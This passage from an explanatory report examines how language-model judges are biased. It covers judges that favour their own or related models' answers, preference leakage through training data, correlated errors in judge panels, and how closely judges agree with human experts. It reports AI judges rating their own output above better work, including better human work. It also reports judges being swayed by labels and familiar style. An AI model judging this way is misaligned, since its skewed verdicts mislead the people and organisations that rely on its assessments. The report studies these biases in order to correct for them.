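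Answers to open-ended tasks are harder to match, because other models decided which answer was worse. GPT-4's −18 points may be an example. Its replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

The main test also leaves out pairs in which the judge's own answer is only as good as its rival's. Yang and colleagues used only such pairs, so the 89.6% reduction cannot be applied to their figures. Their baseline already allows for indecision, and guessing alone would not explain why LongCat chose its own answer on 74% of pairs, since a guessing judge would choose its own answers about as often as its rivals'. But the LongCat result could still come from a preference for a certain style, or from differences in quality that the scores did not capture. To rule these out, Yang and colleagues would have to compare similar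 answers from another model with the same rivals' answers and see whether LongCat chose those as often.

### The effect of the words "your own"

Most of these experiments hid the source of each answer. In an early test of the effect of showing it, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary had its own name on it. On the other set, the labels had no clear effect.

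Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of labels on answers with no writing style to reveal the author. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple program could identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

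Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points.

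The researchers then described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The real author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered those labelled as another model's, and six judges did both.

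The effect was smaller and less uniform when the models judged research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and raised the novelty score, but it lowered the feasibility score.

An organiser should therefore remove names and any wording that tells the judge it wrote an answer. This prevents the label effect, but the judge may still prefer a familiar style, because the style remains visible in the text. The finding that self-preference disappeared without labels comes from lists of story elements and may not hold for the memos and reports that models usually judge.

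In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), labelling medical answers with the names of the models that wrote them slightly reduced self-preference. The labels were real model names rather than the words "your own", and a judge may not connect its product name with itself.

### What to assume about current judges

Ansari and colleagues' study is among the best evidence on recent models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other judges gave them. The translation study *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* made the same kind of comparison, but in Ansari and colleagues' study every judge ranked the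 same answers.

All eight models ranked their own answers closer to first place than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Moving up one place in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places adds about 17 percentage points to a model's win rate. The bias persisted when the judges ranked answers without a scoring rubric. It was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

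Comparing verdicts on the same answer prevents a model from appearing biased just because it writes well. But the other judges' average is not the correct rank, and Ansari and colleagues did not use a control like Roytburg's. Models may also disagree about what makes a good medical answer, and each presumably writes the kind it rates highly. That would produce a positive bias even if no model recognised its own work. A company that uses a contestant as the judge has the same problem whatever causes the bias, because the judge gives that contestant extra wins.

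It is therefore reasonable to expect a current model to show some self-preference when it judges its own answers, but the size of the effect is much less certain, and even its direction can vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its rivals in Yang and colleagues' test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself on the medical questions. Since the models, tasks and methods all differed, we cannot attribute the change to the newer model alone. Neither the 17 points nor the 89.6% reduction can serve as a correction to another judge's win rate.

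Judges also vary when they assess answers from their developer's other models as well as their own. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices with those of human annotators and unrelated judges, and found favouritism in nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations about customer complaints. All four favoured their own model family, but GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'.

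In the invented case as first described, the judge was a model related to A, not A itself, so measurements of self-preference do not directly show how much that judge would favour A.

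## Favouritism between related models, and what a panel of judges adds

An organiser can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers, but a judge may also favour answers from related models. Family preference means favouring answers from models of the same developer or lineage more than their quality justifies. Related models often share training data and methods, so they tend to write alike.

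### Comparing judges on the same contestant

Awuni and colleagues, whose judges often changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, designed their experiment mainly to measure family preference. For each of the 194 prompts, one judge from each of the four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge saw an answer it had written, so self-preference could not affect the results.

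Comparing the wins a judge gives its own family with those it gives other families cannot separate bias from quality. The Qwen judge, for example, may give Qwen more wins because Qwen's answers are better. Suppose all four judges are perfectly fair and Qwen deserves to win 60% of its comparisons. Each comparison has one winner, so the win rates a judge gives the four families must average 50%, and the other three families average about 47%. The Qwen judge then gives Qwen a win rate about 13 points above the average for the other families, even though it has no bias.

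Awuni and colleagues instead compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support. In the fair example, all four judges give Qwen 60%, so the difference is zero.

The algebra shows why this works. Let P(j, c) be the share of wins that judge j gives to family c:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the general strength of family c's answers, and γ_jc is the extra support that judge j in particular gives them. The strengths add up to zero across the four families. The extra support adds up to zero across the families for each judge, and across the judges for each family. For a family f and its own judge, the two tests therefore measure

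support for f − the same judge's average support for the other families = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

support for f − the other judges' average support for f = 4/3 × γ_ff

Only the second result does not depend on b_f, the strength of the answers. The table shows both results for each family. The last column follows from the first column because each judge's support averages 50%.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges, in points | Difference within one judge's verdicts, in points |
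|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Testing for favouritism within one judge's verdicts makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral. The results correlate at 0.95 with the families' strength on the Bradley-Terry scale, so this test mostly measures which family writes better answers. When judges are compared on the same contestant, Qwen and Yi show the same favouritism, and all four families receive more support from their own judge than from the other judges, by an average of 6.7 points.

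That figure compares a related judge with judges who favour their own model families, partly at the contestant's expense. Measured against the average of all four judges, the extra support is only about 5 points. The size also depends on which judges are included, and without the Qwen judge the average difference falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points. It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

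### Better answers or more familiar ones

Comparing judges controls for a family's average strength, but related judges could still be better at recognising when a particular answer from their family deserves to win. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. They could match 248 of these with verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, family preference was 0.370 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 59% win rate. If the judges had favoured related models for qualities that people also recognised, accounting for the human verdict should have lowered this figure, but it went from 0.370 to 0.382.

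The two researchers gave the same label to only two thirds of the pairs, so the human check is rough and would miss small differences in quality.

A more likely explanation is that judges favour familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and higher probabilities mean that the text is more predictable to that model. Awuni and colleagues recorded the judges' probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. A typical token had a probability of about 50% when the answer came from the judge's own family and 25% when it came from another. Judges tended to choose the more predictable answer, and once the analysis accounted for predictability, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale.

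The 61% does not measure how much of the favouritism familiarity causes, because something else, such as shared training data, could make an answer both predictable to a judge and attractive to it for other reasons. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to vary how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity is not a complete explanation. Pombal and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared answers that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of answers to programming tasks, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in unrelated models' code. On medical answers the ratio was only 1.03. These figures measure self-preference, and family preference may depend more on familiarity.

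An effect of the size Awuni and colleagues found would contribute little to a 94% win rate, since an increase of 0.3 on the log-odds scale turns a deserved 92% into 94%, or about one extra win in 50. It matters much more in a close contest. The 6.7-point average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, though the two measures are not the same. All four families they tested are open models that are old by late-2026 standards, and they counted order reversals as ties, which hides some favouritism.

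### How a judge's taste passes through training data

Models from different companies can be related, because developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by an existing one. The student picks up the existing model's habits, and a judge with the same habits may then favour the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

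GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might have included another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged comparisons between the trained models.

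The preference leakage score measures how far each of two judges favours its own student. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The score for the pair is the average of two terms, one for each student. The term for i's student is

(WR(i, i) − average) / average, where average = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

The term for j's student has the same form, with i and j swapped. Suppose the GPT-4o judge gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and the Gemini judge gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, each term is 10/50, and the score is 20%. The score equals the percentage-point gap between the judges only when the students are evenly matched on average. If the judges gave GPT-4o's student 85% and 75%, the gap would be 10 points but the score about 16%.

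| Models that supplied the answers and judged | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama gave nearly the same verdicts on each other's students. They may have similar preferences, in which case both might favour either student over an unrelated model, and this score would not detect that bias.

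Three further experiments used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They covered the type of relationship, the make-up of the training data and the training method. The score fell as the judge became more distantly related to the source of the training data.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
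| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for a company checking its judge, because the bias persisted through an extra generation of training. A student can therefore share a judge's habits without being trained on the judge's own answers. The low score in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, since a judge that often guesses cannot consistently favour any model.

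The score also rose with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, and no share was clearly safe. It was only 5.2% when the existing models chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students, as they did about as well as guessing when asked whether a related student had written an answer. The students' writing did contain recognisable traits, because a small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove some of these traits. For GPT-4o and Gemini's students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without their style, to 9.8% without their formatting and to 11.2% without their wording. Some of each drop may have come from the rewriting itself, because it made all the answers sound more like the same model.

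Human labels provide a more direct test. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, each with one answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's mistakes favoured the student, with an error rate 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred the student's. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help. However, GPT-4 might have favoured the students' answers for their length or tone even if it had not supplied the training data.

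Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so an organiser often cannot tell which judges are related to which contestants.

### Related models in rubric and image tests

Family preference also appears when a judge marks answers against a list of precise criteria. Pombal and colleagues turned the hidden tests for 177 programming problems into pass/fail criteria and asked 12 models to predict which tests each program would pass. Running the programs gave the correct results. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it wrongly marked a failed test as passed, then divided the rate for programs written by models in its own family by the rate for programs written by unrelated models.

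The ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma judges. The GPT ratios are large, but GPT-5's is based on few errors, because it judged about 97% of all the tests correctly and rarely passed a failed test for any model. Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to notice. On medical answers, where the majority of five judges served as the standard, GPT-5's ratio was 1.4. The two Llama judges were stricter with related models, with ratios below 0.8.

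In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that handle both images and text write captions for 4,500 images and then score one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were.

Four of the models were built on Qwen language models, though not all by Qwen's developer. Nine of the 12 pairings in which one of these four judged another showed favouritism. Only one other group of four that could be formed from the 12 models had more such pairings. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which reused parts of its training data or of data derived from it. Yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have different developers, strongly favoured each other, and Koyama and colleagues could not determine why. The study covered only one-sentence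 captions, but it is further evidence that a developer's name does not reliably show which models are related.

### The case for a panel

If each judge favours different contestants, combining several judges should partly cancel out the favouritism. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an influential early case for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most evaluations relied on one large model such as GPT-4. They found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets, showed less bias towards its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

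Panels should also reduce ordinary mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. This is the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). But if the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent such judges are. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four main tests were language inference tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

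On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for effective sample size, with judges in place of repeated runs, then gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine verdicts were therefore worth about as much as two independent ones. At this correlation, five judges provide almost two effective votes, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

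All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. They were right on 90.9% of these, so about one unanimous answer in 11 was wrong. If judges with the same error rates had made their errors independently, only about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong.

The fourth test, RewardBench, is the closest to a comparison of language models. Each item has two answers to the same prompt, one of which is known to be better.

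| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected accuracy if the judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any test. However, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and an organiser needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. Without one, an organiser might still prefer a panel to the risk of choosing a poor judge.

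An obvious reason for judges to make errors on the same questions is that they all do worse on hard ones. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, but it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on MNLI and the accuracy expected of independent judges. Changing the prompt's wording or adding randomness to the judges' output hardly affected the number of effective votes, while asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

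Using judges from more varied developers did not solve the problem either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different families: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven provided 1.93 effective votes. Giving more accurate judges more weight helped little, because weighting cannot supply information that all the judges lack.

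A much larger panel has the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of inference task and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure. They also compared how the panel split with how people split. If 60 people in 100 choose one answer and 40 another, an ideal panel would divide the same way. The 32 judges reproduced such splits about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. On a test of whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 did about as well as one or two people.

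Choosing judges whose errors differ can make a panel more accurate. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with less similar models. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new members were individually less accurate. They needed human labels to choose the replacements.

The figure of two effective votes does not hold for every task. Most of these tests asked for a label rather than a preference between long answers, and RewardBench is only one preference test. Where answers are easier to verify, unanimous errors can be very rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. At least four of the six were real shared mistakes, each based on a convention or rule of thumb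 that all the models used. Those models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that relies on the same convention would presumably accept the same mistake.

Correlation between judges also limits how much a panel can narrow the uncertainty in a win rate. Nine judges would give the company in the invented case 450 verdicts on its 50 tasks. At the correlation Kohli found, these would carry about as much information as 109 independent verdicts, and possibly less, because extra judges do not add new tasks.

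### What a mixed panel removes and what it keeps

To see what a panel can correct, it helps to divide the lead that a judge gives system A into three parts:

lead according to one judge = A's real lead + effect of shared tastes + that judge's own favouritism

Averaging over judges from different families reduces the bias that differs between judges. If one judge favours A and another favours B equally, the two biases roughly cancel. Averaging does not reduce the bias that all the judges share.

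Suppose A and B are equally good, but every judge likes A's formatting enough to add 1 to its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale. A judge related to A adds another 1. That judge alone gives A 88% of the wins, while an unrelated judge gives it 73%. A panel of the related judge and two unrelated ones gives an average of 78%. If a judge related to B, with equally strong favouritism, replaces one of the unrelated judges, the average falls to 70%, which is still 20 points above the correct result of 50%.

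A majority vote can make a shared taste look stronger than it does in any one judge's verdicts. If nine unrelated judges each choose A 73% of the time, and chance alone determines when they choose B, the majority will choose A on about 93% of tasks. Two equally good systems could therefore produce almost the same result as the 94% in the invented case. The effect is weaker when the judges tend to choose B on the same tasks. Averaging the nine judges' win rates instead of taking a majority on each task would leave the figure at 73%.

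Results from real panels fit this division. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, the largest from each of five model families. Judging alone, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. For the panel's verdict, the ratio was about 4. Some favouritism remained, partly because different judges had wrongly passed the same failures. In the image study, a weighted combination of five judges nearly eliminated measured self-preference and agreed with people about as well as the best single judge did.

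In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored ten models' diagnoses of 300 patients. The judges agreed closely but were consistently stricter than panels of human experts, so averaging their scores could not correct for this. Strictness towards every contestant would not change who wins a comparison, but a shared preference for detailed answers would change the result if only one contestant wrote them.

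The make-up of a panel also affects who wins. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel of all four families and panels in which one judge was related to one contestant. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these differences, because judges also vary in accuracy and in how strongly presentation order affects them.

Artificial Analysis draws its judges for office-work tests from three developers. When a model from one of them is compared with a model from a fourth developer, only the first model has a related judge on the panel, and that judge decides about a third of the comparisons. If the 6.7-point figure applied, the first model would still gain about 2 points, though much less than it might if the related judge decided every comparison.

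Counting developers can also give the wrong number of independent views. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four judges, all OpenAI models, to find the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. The study concludes that the four judges represented two lineages with different biases, and that one lineage tended to blame earlier steps. The result of combining their verdicts would therefore depend on how many judges came from each lineage.

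### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Some researchers use a panel's average to correct each judge. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers, which gave each judge its own set of Elo ratings. They then used a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changes those ratings. The network uses measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, which can help it detect self-preference. They trained the network without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

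On 100 new prompts, the method reduced the typical spread between judges' ratings from 194 to 71 Elo points and raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. The correction made individual judges more like the panel, but the plain average of the uncorrected judges correlated better with human ratings, at 0.89.

The method can only be as good as that average. Zhang and colleagues describe its effect with a simplified formula:

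corrected bias = α × the judge's own bias + (1 − α) × the average bias

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α pulls the judge more strongly towards the consensus. If one judge overrates A by 50 Elo points and another underrates it by 50, the average bias is zero and both judges improve. If every judge overrates A by 50 points, the average bias is also 50, and the correction changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

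One of their experiments shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread between judges fell further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below where it had started. The judges agreed more closely but were less accurate, which the researchers could tell only because they had human ratings.

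## What is lost when no human judges the answers

Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so an organiser has to check their verdicts against an outside standard. If the tasks have correct answers, an answer key is enough. Otherwise people have to judge, and they make mistakes too. Model judges rank contestants in much the same order as an answer key would. At best they agree with an expert almost as often as a second expert would, and at worst little more often than chance.

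### Rankings that match an answer key

The best evidence for model judges comes from questions with known answers that the judge could not see. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) turned five well-known benchmarks into pairwise contests, on subjects including school mathematics, graduate-level science and obscure facts. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out their answers. A judge, usually OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, then compared two answers and picked which was more likely to be correct. They fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with their ranking by accuracy.

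On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

The exception was SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The judge could answer only 4.9% of these itself, fewer than any of the models it was ranking. It still put only 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, while a random ranking would get half wrong. When the judge instead marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, 38% of the pairs were in the wrong order. A judge can apparently pick the more plausible of two answers even when it cannot answer the question itself.

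Other weak judges did worse. The table shows the share of pairs in the wrong order on SimpleQA. Most of the figures are calculated from the paper's rank correlations.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Wrong order, answers compared | Wrong order, answers marked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
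| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Direct comparison was the better method for three of the four weak judges, but phi-4's ranking by this method was still not much better than random. When phi-4 marked answers separately, its ranking was worse than random because it usually counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which penalised models that gave this response. Gemma's separate marks ranked the models well even though it accepted 91% of attempted answers, because the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models.

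Remeli and Hardt also tested whether style or family preference had distorted the rankings. They added terms for both to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Chatbot Arena did for style, and the rankings hardly changed. This is surprising, because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to decide on something other than correctness.

One cue o3 used to judge answers was repetition. Some models continue after their final answer, repeating it or making up further questions and answering those too. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to answers that had none and had o3 compare the pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time if neither was altered, 29% if the repetition was in the first answer, and 81% if it was in the second. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear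 effect, but that test used only 108 pairs.

Repetition was a useful cue for ranking the models because less accurate models repeated themselves more. A detector found repetition in 98% of the answers from the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B and in none of GPT-4o's. Two leading models are unlikely to differ in such an obvious way, so a judge comparing them would have to rely on other cues, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

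### How a correct ranking can have the wrong gaps

A correlation does not depend on scale. If a judge tripled every gap between models, their order and the correlation with accuracy would stay the same. Remeli and Hardt's result therefore supports using model judges to rank many models, but not to measure how far apart two systems are, which is what a company comparing them wants to know.

Suppose A answers 80% of questions correctly and B answers 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 24% of the questions and only B on 14%. On the other 62%, both are right or both are wrong. If the judge always recognises a correct answer when there is just one, then

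A's win rate = 24% + 62% × q

where q is how often the judge chooses A on the remaining questions. If it has no preference there, q is 0.5 and A wins 55% of the comparisons. If it likes A's style and q is 0.9, A wins 80%. A is ahead in both cases, as it should be. B would come first only if the judge chose B on more than 58% of those questions. The ranking can therefore survive a considerable bias that makes the win rate useless as a measure of the gap.

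A ranking also cannot show that all the models are bad, because one still ranks first even if they all get nearly everything wrong.

### Why questions with right answers may be a special case

Repetition no longer affected o3's judgments when one answer was right and the other wrong. In much office work, the answers do not differ in this way. Two legal memos may both state the law correctly but differ in what they emphasise, what they leave out and how practical their advice is. Such a pair resembles the 58% of comparisons that correctness could not decide.

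Developers also have a reason to make their systems look good to judges. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win pairwise comparisons, and they leave open whether their findings extend to tasks without an answer key.

### Office work judged by professionals

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's office-work test, based on their own work. Each task took an expert seven hours on average. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled files from models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

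OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts' verdicts on the 220 tasks it made public. To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0 if the professional's won and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = average of (1 − |expert's score − grader's score|)

The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A tie gets half credit against a win or a loss, so a grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%.

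The five-point difference makes the grader look closer to the experts than it probably is. Suppose there are no ties, every pair has a correct winner, and all mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree 70.8% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that also errs independently and agrees with such an expert 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. The grader is therefore about eight points less accurate than the expert, although the agreement rates differ by only five points. Even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time.

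The grader and the experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. They agreed less about capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this lower agreement to models' tendency to favour their own answers. A buyer choosing between two leading systems, one of them related to the grader, should therefore expect less agreement than the average.

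The automated grader could not grade some tasks because it had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, and they recommend using experts over it. The 65.7% applies to that grader, not to the newer panel in GDPval-AA.

### Research proposals judged by researchers

Agreement is much lower for research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. The final test had 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with its labels about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these labels 60% of the time. The other models scored between about 41% and the high 50s, all within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude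 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

This test is too small to rank the models reliably, because each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. But it shows that models that lead on other benchmarks can fail to predict experts' choices, even on pairs selected because a researcher thought one proposal was clearly better.

Baig and colleagues found two likely reasons for the failures. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so it must have been wrong on most of the other 18. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy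 on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The other models did not improve consistently.

Agreement this low would matter a great deal in the invented case, where the judge chose A 47 times and B three times, a win rate of 94% for A. If experts read all 50 pairs and agreed with the judge on 30 of them, A's win rate by the experts' choices would be between 54% and 66%. It would be 54% (27 wins) if those 30 pairs included all three of B's wins, and 66% (33 wins) if they included none. One model reached 60% agreement on research proposals, but the company cannot assume the same figure for its memos. If A's memos are plainly better, the judge and the experts may agree on nearly every pair.

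### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards the group expects of human work, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

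A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed the difference.

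The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An organiser who relied on those verdicts could have concluded that the models outperformed the employees. A mixed panel might not correct this if all its judges undervalue the same qualities in human work. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A judge with the same weaknesses may not detect them in reports it didn't write.

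Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard, so these results reflect what one employer values. Another employer might care less about original ideas and more about speed.

### Choosing a grading method without expert scores

Human scores can also show which way of instructing a judge works best. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), compared five ways of using models to score single answers. The simplest gave the model a scoring rubric and one answer in a single prompt. Three others had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into smaller criteria, or check a list of items one at a time. The last used software to optimise the prompt automatically.

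The researchers measured how far each grader's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a share of the scoring scale. The table shows these errors for GPT-4.1 with three of the methods. In the non-expert row, administrative assistants scored the essays, and research assistants with little biology training scored the biology answers.

| Grader | Student essays | Biology answers | Replies to harmful requests | DNA-ordering tasks |
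|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple rubric | 13% | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, rubric rewritten by a model | 13% | 13% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, automatically optimised prompt | 20% | 12% | 47% | 19% |
| Non-expert people | 16% | 19% | not tested | not tested |

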